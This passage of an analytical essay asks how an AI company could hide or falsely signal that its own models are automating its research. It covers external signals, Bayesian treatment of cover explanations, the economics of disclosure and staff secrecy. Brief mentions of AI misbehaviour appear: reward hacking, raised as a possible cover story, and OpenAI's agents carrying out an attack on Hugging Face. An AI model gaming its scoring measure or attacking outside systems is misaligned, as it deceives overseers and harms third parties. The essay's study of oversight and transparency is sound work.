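# How easily an AI company could hide signs that AI is automating its research

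## What outsiders can see of an AI company's research

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, such as writing the code for an experiment, monitoring a training run, or choosing what to study next. Leading companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), already give much of the coding to their own models, but say that people still set the direction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, uses a looser definition that covers any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. That would include a good autocomplete, so it is more useful to ask how much of the work the models do and how much judgement the work takes.

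Outsiders have reason to care mainly because better software, meaning better training methods on chips the company already has, could speed up AI progress quickly. New capabilities, including dangerous ones in hacking or biology, could then arrive faster than governments or the public could prepare. Such a speed-up would also need few new buildings, and buildings are the easiest thing for outsiders to count. Toner and colleagues think it possible that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely that is.

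### The signals

An external signal is anything that a person outside the company can observe and that is more likely, or less likely, if AI is doing the research. The main ones are these:

- Serving capacity: usage limits, prices and waiting times. Serving means running a model to answer customers, and a company that wants more compute (chips, and time on them) for internal use may squeeze it.
- Publications: how many papers the company's researchers put out, and how much of their method they disclose.
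- Power use at data centres: what satellite photographs and utility records reveal about electricity demand.
- Fundraising and chip orders: how much money the company raises, and what hardware it buys or rents.
- Research headcount: how many researchers and engineers the company hires or lets go, and how senior they are.
- Releases: how often new models come out, and how large the internal-public gap looks, meaning the lead of the best internal model over the best released one.
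- Staff talk: interviews, posts, leaks, resignations and formal whistleblowing.

Several of these reveal a company's size much better than how it uses its resources. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about data centres. (An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing process in which AI improves AI.) A building full of chips that serve weak models to consumers looks much like one full of chips that run powerful internal agents, and most of the construction would come before the research speed-up. Outsiders could in principle add up a company's chips and subtract those its customers must be using to estimate how many are left for other uses. According to the essay, this would be very hard because the public would need to know how much compute each model takes to run and how heavily customers use it.

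OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company moved its strongest model, Astra, into more secure research environments in August 2026. In the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the spare chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, and the total for the training work that OpenAI analysed barely changed. Someone with exact readings of the company's electricity use would probably have noticed nothing, although use of its strongest model had more than halved.

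### Silence, cover explanations and falsehoods

A company that finished a strong model in spring and has not released it by autumn can say nothing about it. It can also cover for the delay with an innocent reason, which may be true or false. The forum essay imagines a company that says its model is prone to reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores it) and needs more work. Or the company can make a false statement, for instance that it has no better model than the one on sale.

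Silence carries little risk for a company as long as nobody has a right to an answer, but outsiders can still draw conclusions from whatever signals remain. A cover explanation is harder for outsiders to deal with because it may be true. For example, a company might say that its model cheats on tests, which could be true even if the model is also running half the company's experiments. The company would then have misled outsiders without lying. Lying is riskiest for the company, because a document or a former employee could later contradict the false claim, and because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, the document that US law requires before a public share sale.

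So far, this section has covered how a company could suppress a signal, meaning hide a sign of something real from outsiders. A company can also fake a signal by producing a sign of something that isn't happening. There are reasons to do either with signs of research automation.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

Competition is the most obvious reason for a company to hide that AI is automating its research. The forum essay predicts that if one company visibly pulled ahead, the others would race harder, since the winner might take everything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a more commercial reason. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that can do their work may be worth more to the company than the licence fees it would earn, and selling it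 would give competitors the same help. So a company might gradually release fewer models and say less about its best systems.

The risk of theft is another reason for secrecy. A foreign state that stole a model able to automate research could close the gap quickly if it had the chips to run it, and the heavier security needed to guard against this tends to bring secrecy with it. According to the essay, a company may also hide its progress because it fears nationalisation, or fears that public alarm over catastrophe or lost jobs will lead the government to force a slowdown. But a government that saw military value in the work might itself insist on secrecy.

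Evidence that companies already act on these motives is thin, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before its release, and an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Ordinary testing before a launch would produce the same delays. Shortly after GPT-5 launched in 2025, most of the researchers quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* believed that the companies' best internal models were a single release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a start-up that builds training data for AI coders, said that companies weren't releasing the supposed hidden models because they didn't have them.

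For now, the reasons to advertise are at least as strong. AI companies have to raise money repeatedly, and their valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical lead. A famous product also helps them hire and win customers. These incentives tempt companies to overstate their progress. When Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more about how AI was speeding up its own work, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the move "also a positioning play", but added that this made the admission no less real. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The June announcement also urged an industry-wide pause, which would be unusual in marketing,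 though warning about a product can also make it seem more powerful.

If AI systems do more of the research, a company has less need to talk about its work to attract staff, and fundraising is the main reason left to do so. The forum essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, a guess from the middle of a range that runs from $70 million to $2 trillion. It suggests that a company could cover this by selling weaker models, or by giving a few rich industries such as quantitative finance limited access to strong ones. A commenter replied that the evidence so far points away from secrecy. That was a fair reading of the companies' behaviour, and events in the autumn of 2026 have mostly strengthened it, but that behaviour is weak evidence of what a company would do once it no longer needed outside capital.

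### What the Georgetown workshop wanted to measure

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop with people from the leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants listed indicators of how far research automation had gone. Toner and colleagues marked which indicators looked especially feasible to collect right away and which would be especially valuable.

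| Indicator | Feasible now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **General abilities of AI models** | | |
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | yes | yes |
| Completing "messy" tasks with vague goals and much context | | yes |
| Learning new facts and skills on the fly | | yes |
| **Benchmarks of AI research skills** | | |
| Software and hardware engineering | yes | |
| Conducting experiments | yes | |
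| Coming up with ideas | | |
| Strategy and leadership | | |
| **Signs from inside AI companies** | | |
| How the research budget divides among staff, AI tools and compute | | |
| Hiring and layoffs in research | | |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI | | yes |
| Which tasks make up AI research | | |
| Gap between internal and released models | yes | |
| Measured pace of research progress | yes | yes |
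| Researchers' own impressions | yes | yes |

Anyone can run the benchmarks on a public model, but they show only what the model could do in a lab, not how the lab uses it. Anthropic acknowledges this in *When AI builds itself*, writing that showing AI's effect on AI development takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The indicators in the table's last group provide such evidence, but nearly all of them need the company's cooperation. Hiring is the main exception, and it received neither mark. Toner and colleagues warn that it may lag, because a company could sideline its human researchers well before it changed whom it hires or fires.

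Their main finding about access is that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies have little incentive to collect the data. What they do collect may be commercially sensitive, and they may choose what to share to support a story that attracts investors. The transparency rules that the EU and California had recently adopted did little about any of these indicators. The workshop also concluded that better data might not settle the argument, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau each hold assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. The first group, for example, can expect a breakthrough to remove whatever the second group sees as a bottleneck.

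### What the companies volunteer

Since the workshop reported, the two best-known companies have released far more. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to grade its AI research work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the model does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly.

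The share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how fast research progresses. Toner and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If the 26% were also 26% of the hours the research used to take, and Claude now did all of it instantly, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, or from something the index doesn't count.

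On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, it reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and that in the preceding six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more compute. OpenAI gave no threshold that the data had to meet for the system to count as an "intern", so the claim rests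 on the company's own judgement.

Running time is a weak measure. In an October 2026 study of its own workforce, Anthropic reported that its agents had overtaken its staff in hours worked that March. But the study also found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a human to answer, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The study gave outsiders a rare inside look at hiring too. The share of juniors among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. The study could not establish AI as the sole cause, because the technical teams kept growing and the company was changing its structure at the same time, as the Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) explains. Anthropic had its own personnel files and 17 staff interviews to work from,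 which is much more than an outsider has from counting job advertisements.

All these figures are self-measured, and outside reviewers have criticised that kind of evidence before. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research, which drew on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

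METR then made its own measurement, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training information, compute figures and results from unreleased models. It published its estimate soon afterwards. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and stressed how uncertain that share was. The estimate is above the 1.35 ceiling, which fits METR's observation that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. In informal Slack polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

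METR itself pointed out weaknesses in the figure. It rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, whose tasks are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could also redact non-public information, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

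## How an innocent explanation weakens a signal

Outsiders without METR's kind of access have only the signs they can see and whatever the company says about them. Suppose a company cuts the number of messages that paying customers may send each week. It may have moved chips from customers to AI systems that do its research, or it may have run short of chips because its product became popular, which is the explanation it gives. An outsider can use probability to work out how suspicious to be before and after hearing that explanation. Even with invented numbers, the calculation shows several things that are easy to get wrong by intuition.

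### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a new observation should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that it is true against nine that it is false. The observer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the observation is three times as probable when the claim is true, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%.

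The strength of a sign depends only on the ratio between how often it appears at companies with automated research and how often it appears at other companies. A sign that appears at 90% of both groups is no evidence either way. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a sign neutral, meaning that it leaves every observer's belief unchanged, whatever that belief was.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts, makes the same point with hardly any algebra. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer thinks analysts usually go wrong by picking a favourite explanation and collecting everything that fits it, without noticing that most of it fits the rival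 explanations too. His remedy is a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. For each row, the analyst asks how probable the evidence would be under each explanation, and deletes the row if it doesn't help choose between them. The US National Academies describe this as perhaps the best known structured method for intelligence analysis.

Tighter customer limits show that something is straining a company's supply of chips, but they are much less useful for working out what.

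### A worked example

Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 10% to "automation", the claim that a company has quietly handed most of its research to its own AI systems, and 30% to "shortage", the claim that the company doesn't have enough chips to meet customer demand. Assume for now that the two are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

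Automation and a shortage, when present, each lead the company to tighten its limits with probability 0.8. Limits also tighten for unrelated reasons, such as a crackdown on account sharing, with probability 0.05. The usual way to combine such causes is a noisy-OR, in which each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to appear only if all of them fail. With neither automation nor a shortage, the limits tighten 5% of the time. With one of the two, they tighten with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 81%, because they stay unchanged only if that cause fails (0.2) and the unrelated reasons fail too (0.95). With both, the probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 96%.

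Now the limits tighten. Averaging over whether there was a shortage, the probability of this was 0.3 × 0.962 + 0.7 × 0.81, or about 0.86, if the company has automated its research, and 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.28, if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is about 3.1, which raises the probability of automation from 10% to about 25%.

Next, suppose that somebody whom outsiders trust confirms the shortage. Among companies with a shortage, those that have automated their research tighten their limits 96% of the time, and those that haven't do so 81% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the probability of automation drops back to about 12%. It stays slightly above the original 10% because a shortage and automation together are a little more likely to tighten the limits than a shortage alone. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe this pattern, in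 which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke the others. Someone who sees a wet pavement suspects rain, and suspects it less after noticing a sprinkler. Proof of automation would likewise make a shortage less likely. After the limits tighten, the probability of a shortage is about 74%, and it would fall to about 34% if a whistleblower then proved that the research was automated.

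A company's unverified claim of a shortage is weaker evidence than a verified shortage. Suppose the company would blame a shortage 90% of the time if there were one and 30% of the time if there weren't. Its statement then lowers the probability of automation from 25% to about 17%. If the company would give this explanation whether or not there was a shortage, the statement is neutral in Milgrom's sense and the probability stays at 25%. Heuer illustrates this with made-up evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, since Saddam might promise to hold back and then strike, or threaten to strike and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad would be evidence of an attack, because they are more likely if one is coming.

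So an outsider who hears a company blame a shortage should ask how likely the company would be to say so if it weren't true. That chance depends partly on the company's record, the penalties for lying and how likely somebody is to check. If it were 5% instead of 30%, the company's word would bring the probability down to about 13%, almost as far as independent confirmation does.

If a company blames a shortage and trusted outsiders find none, the probability of automation rises to about 64%, because the most common innocent cause has been ruled out and only the unrelated reasons remain as alternatives. Offering no explanation is also worse for the company than blaming a shortage. Under the 90% and 30% assumption, silence raises the probability to about 49%, since a company with a real shortage would nearly always have mentioned it.

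The result also depends heavily on how common the innocent cause is. If the prior probability of a shortage were 70%, tighter limits would raise the probability of automation only to about 15%, even before the company gave any explanation. A company would hardly need a cover explanation in a year when every AI company is short of chips.

Observers who agree on every ratio can still reach different conclusions if they started from different probabilities. Someone who began at 50% would be at about 75% after the limits tightened and at 54% after a verified shortage. This is part of the worry raised at the Georgetown workshop that better data might not settle the argument about automation, although participants also disagreed about the ratios.

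Several signs strengthen the case for automation only to the extent that their innocent explanations are separate. Suppose the company tightens its limits, raises its prices and lets its responses slow down in the same month. A single shortage would produce all three. If the three always occur together, they count as one observation, and the probability of automation is still 25%. An observer who multiplied the odds by 3.1 for each sign would wrongly put it at about 76%.

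### A true explanation that doesn't clear the company

So far the example has treated automation and the shortage as unrelated, which is doubtful. AI systems that do research use a lot of chips, both to run themselves and to run their experiments, so a company that automated its research might well be short of chips for its customers.

Suppose, then, that automation causes a chip shortage 90% of the time, while companies without it still have a 30% chance of one. Tighter limits now raise the probability of automation to about 27%. When outsiders verify the shortage, the probability rises very slightly, to about 28%. Wellman and Henrion's paper also covers this case, in which confirming one cause makes another more credible. The company has said nothing false, because the shortage is real, but its explanation leaves out why the chips ran short.

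| What outsiders know | Probability of automation if it is unrelated to shortages | Probability of automation if it causes a shortage 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| Limits have tightened | 25% | 27% |
| Limits have tightened, and the company blames a shortage, as it would in any case | 25% | 27% |
| Limits have tightened, and the company blames a shortage, as it would 90% of the time if true and 30% if false | 17% | 28% |
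| Limits have tightened, and the same company says nothing | 49% | 25% |
| Limits have tightened, and trusted outsiders confirm a shortage | 12% | 28% |
| Limits have tightened, and trusted outsiders find no shortage | 64% | 20% |

The last two rows swap places between the columns. An investigator who finds out whether a shortage exists will learn something useful in one world and be misled in the other, unless they know which world they are in. With these numbers, the break-even point is where automation causes a shortage about 85% of the time. If it does so less often, confirming the shortage still helps the company, though by less than before. At 60%, for instance, the probability of automation falls only from about 26% to 21%.

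The investigator would do better to find out what used the chips. A shortage points towards automation if it came from a jump in internal use, and away from it if it came from a jump in customer traffic. The cause is harder to establish than the shortage itself, and the company holds most of the relevant records.

### Hard to fake and hard to suppress

A piece of evidence has at least two strengths, because seeing it and not seeing it can change an observer's beliefs by very different amounts. Seeing a sign that is hard to fake is strong evidence of automation, since companies without automation rarely show it. The absence of a sign is strong evidence against automation when the sign is hard to suppress, because companies with automation nearly always show it. A sign can easily be hard to fake without being hard to suppress, or the reverse.

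A demonstration of capability is the clearest example of a sign that is hard to fake and easy to withhold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company with automated research would publish a result, produced by its own AI, that beats anything its rivals have. The chance is that low because the company mostly prefers to stay quiet. A company without automated research would have a 1% chance of publishing such a result. If an outsider starts with a 10% probability that the company has automated its research, seeing the result multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 69%. Not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 8%, so the absence of a demonstration is almost no evidence that the company has nothing to demonstrate. Companies also withhold finished models for ordinary reasons, which makes the absence even weaker evidence.

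Perhaps 95% of companies that had automated their research would need a very large number of chips, but so would 50% of the others, because they serve so many customers. Seeing the chips raises the probability that a company has automated its research from 10% to about 17%. Establishing that it has no large supply, whether owned or rented, lowers the probability to about 1%. Satellite photographs of data centres are therefore much better for ruling companies out than for identifying the ones that have automated their research.

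The political scientist Robert Jervis made a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states manage the impressions they give one another. According to the profile *Robert Jervis* in a political science journal, he separated signals of intention, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. Jervis's signals are a much narrower category than external signals. A chief executive's remark that people still set the research agenda is a signal in his sense, while a working model that outsiders can test is close to an index.

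Few signs of research automation are pure indices, though. An index is convincing because it is much harder or more expensive to produce when the thing it points to isn't there. A published proof that anyone can check shows that somebody solved the problem, but not that the AI did so without help from a team of mathematicians. To establish that, an outsider would have to give the model fresh problems and watch. Tighter customer limits look costly because they annoy people who pay, but a company can tighten them for any reason, and the cost is the same whether or not AI is automating its research.

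Jervis's distinction is mainly about faking, and Heuer's advice is more useful on suppression. He suggests rating each item in the table of evidence by how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it, and how much reason they would have to. He also warns analysts to be careful with the phrase "there is no evidence that". Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that analysts should have listed a further hypothesis, that India was planning a test and hiding its preparations, and then asked whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if that were so. An unproven hypothesis has no evidence for it, while a disproved hypothesis has evidence against it. He thinks people confuse the two most easily when the hypothesis is deception, because good deception leaves little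 evidence.

This advice could justify paranoia if the absence of signs never counted against a suspicion, because then nothing would. Bayes' rule doesn't allow a sceptic to treat that absence as proof of good concealment. If seeing a sign would raise the probability of automation, failing to see it has to lower the probability at least a little, because an observer's belief before looking is an average of the beliefs that the possible results would lead to. The absence of a demonstration may barely matter, as in the 8% above, but an observer who treats a demonstration as evidence for automation can't also treat its absence as evidence for automation. Heuer keeps the suspicion of deception open only until somebody disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found nothing.

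Outsiders may also fail to use the evidence they do have. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five cases in which intelligence services failed to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever a general assumption about the enemy conflicted with specific reports of preparations, the services trusted the assumption. Analysts nearly made a similar mistake in 1977, when they had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many of them discounted it because they could see no enemy against whom Pretoria would use a bomb. Outsiders may be tempted to assume that AI companies always boast, so a company that isn't boasting has nothing to boast about. That is a sensible starting assumption in 2026, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss leaked research logs from a company that had gone quiet.

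Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests and practices influence which indicators observers find credible. If the same is true of people judging companies, investors may watch revenue and product launches while safety researchers watch resignations, and each group may think the other has missed obvious signs.

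### What silence gives away

In the worked example, silence was suspicious because the company usually had something to say. Economists have a much stronger version of this argument. Under certain conditions, a seller who says nothing about a product's quality fully reveals that it is bad.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why silence counts against a seller, using the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least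 seven". Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. It happens even though Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with these buyers again, which gives the seller the strongest motive to mislead them.

Milgrom gets a similar result for a salesman who can hold back any of his data but can't misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls extreme scepticism, and the salesman reveals everything.

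This argument depends on several conditions. The seller must be unable to lie, either because the law forbids it or because buyers can check the claim afterwards at no cost. Making the statement must cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. In Milgrom's version, this means that they can detect when he withholds it.

For an AI company, what counts as bad news depends on the audience. Investors like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research, so they should read silence as a sign that there is little automation, and a company with a lot of it should want to prove it. The leading companies behaved roughly this way in 2026. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor considering a firm's first public share offering. The officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that their bankers have reviewed and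 an impressive demonstration of the technology. The firm chose what to present, so a careful investor would ask what a better firm would have added.

A regulator worried about a runaway speed-up has the opposite concern, and would be reassured by a company whose staff still do nearly all of the research. In practice, the regulator can't assume that a silent company has automated as much as it possibly could, because the conditions for that inference don't hold. If they did, companies that could reassure the regulator would come forward and prove it.

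First, disclosure is expensive. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey, the accounting theorist Verrecchia (2001) identifies giving useful information to competitors as the most important cost, known as a proprietary cost. His 1983 model showed that with such a cost, companies disclose good news and withhold the rest, even though investors know that silence is a bad sign. In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, an apple is worth $1 and a label costs $10. Buyers will then pay $10 for an unlabelled box. A seller with 20 apples is indifferent, since a label would bring in $20 and cost $10. Sellers with more than 20 apples label their boxes and those with fewer don't, so the unlabelled boxes hold 10 apples on average and the $10 price is right. Buyers can still infer that an unlabelled box is fairly empty, but not that it is completely empty.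 If a label costs $50 or more, no seller uses one, and buyers learn nothing from its absence.

To prove that people still do most of its research, an AI company would have to open its internal logs, experiment records and compute figures to someone outsiders trust, and those records would show rivals how the research works. As Verrecchia's model would predict, Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's evidence by saying that disclosure would help other developers. A company with an innocent record and one with something to hide could both give this reason, so the redactions are weak evidence either way.

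Verrecchia notes, however, that proprietary costs may fade with time, which would explain why companies sometimes hold back information and release it later. A training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year, so a demand for last year's records is harder to refuse than a demand for this month's. Darrough (1993) points out that in some kinds of competition, firms even do better by sharing information and coordinating. An AI company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down might be in that position, because its rivals would be more likely to agree if they could see how fast it was moving.

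The other condition that often fails is that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without helping any competitor. According to Verrecchia's survey, this work led to the explanation that a manager who has the information can safely stay quiet if investors aren't sure whether the manager has it.

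Suppose labels in the apple shop are free again, but one seller in four has never counted the apples and can't prove it. Buyers can't treat every unlabelled box as empty, because some come from sellers who don't know how many apples they have. With these numbers, an unlabelled box sells for about $33. Every seller who has counted fewer than 33 apples therefore leaves the box unlabelled, and about half of the sellers with unlabelled boxes know exactly how many apples are inside.

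Until recently, a company that published no data on research automation might simply not have collected any, given the weak incentives that Toner and colleagues described. If a law required companies to publish whatever they had measured, a company that feared the results would have a reason not to measure, so the law would have to require measurement too.

A company can also mislead without lying by making vague statements. Verrecchia gives the example of a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share. Saying they will be "at least $1" is misleading but true, while saying they will be $2 is a lie. Grossman's buyers would read "at least $1" as $1, but real audiences often don't make that inference. "People still set our research priorities" is true whether a company's staff make every decision or only a handful a month. Some of the work Verrecchia surveys suggests that audiences can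 learn more when there are limits on how vague a manager may be. This supports reporting on a fixed scale, such as Epoch AI's AL0 to AL5, which gives a company less choice of wording.

Some of the models in the survey also cover a manager addressing two audiences that react differently to the same news, such as investors and competitors. Addressing both may make the manager's statements more credible, though not fully revealing. An AI company faces a similar situation when it publishes a figure on automation, because a high number pleases investors but may alarm regulators. Outsiders therefore have somewhat more reason to believe the figure than if it were meant for only one audience. If the company no longer needed outside investors, its remaining incentive would be to publish a low number or none.

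Anthropic's plan to publish its R&D Automation Index regularly makes later silence harder to explain, largely regardless of the figures it reports. A company that has once reported how much of the research its model leads can't plausibly say a year later that it has no idea, so it can no longer rely on the doubt Dye describes about whether a company has the information. Outsiders would also notice a missing edition, which meets Milgrom's condition that they can detect withholding. They would still have to decide whether the company had stopped because the share had become alarming or because the details had become valuable to rivals. Companies that have never published such a figure can stay silent much more easily.

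## Keeping staff from talking

A company that publishes nothing about research automation still employs hundreds or thousands of people who know something about it, and it can keep that information secret only as long as they don't talk. AI companies already restrict what staff can say, mainly to protect ideas from rivals and spies. The same restrictions would help a company hide how much of its research AI was doing.

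### Contracts, compartments and dismissals

Technology companies routinely have staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing what they learn at work. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong one. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In May 2024, Vox reported that people who signed couldn't say that the agreement existed. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

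Such agreements make former employees' silence less informative to outsiders. Silence from people who are free to speak is mild evidence that there is little to be alarmed about, but it is close to no evidence either way if they are barred from speaking out and from mentioning the ban. It became somewhat more informative after the two companies backed away from these agreements in 2024, but the ordinary confidentiality agreements remained. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that those confidentiality agreements were enough to stop them from voicing concerns.

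A company can also tell each employee only what their job requires. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had done this while developing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. But Reuters described the project in July 2024, two months before o1's release, partly from an internal document.

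OpenAI also searches its offices for listening devices. On 30 September 2026 a search team found a recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested an engineer on the product team. OpenAI had gradually cut his access to systems and offices, and it coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. If the accusation is true, it shows that a company's secrets can leak without reaching the public. A foreign government could learn that a company had automated its research long before the company's own regulators did.

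Vetting publications is the most visible of these practices. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Outsiders can notice when a company publishes less, but this is weak evidence that AI is doing its research, because the company would also hold papers back to keep rivals from learning from them. Vetting can also make it harder to hire and keep researchers, who build their careers on published work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish.

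Dismissals are meant to deter the people who remain. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" in early 2024, and that April it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside knew what they had allegedly leaked, and Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* observed that the news of the dismissals had also been leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

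In the best-documented case, OpenAI began looking for the source of a September 2026 article in The Information about the design of its Astra model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, the security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. It dismissed them on 1 October.

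OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said in a statement of 9 October that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny being the source of the article, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job, in remarks quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

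Outsiders can't settle who is right, since OpenAI won't publish its findings, but the effect on colleagues may not depend on the answer. A researcher who sees three people lose their jobs after talking to outside safety experts has a reason to say less to such experts, including the ones the company has invited in. Sayidali and colleagues make the same point about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Hardly anyone could prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and the remaining staff have to guess whether it was.

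But a crackdown gives outsiders information. Within days of the October dismissals, the public knew the names of the three people dismissed, the dates, the demand to see their phones and the subject of the leak. A company trying to hide something would have to weigh that publicity against the deterrent effect.

### How fast industrial secrets spread

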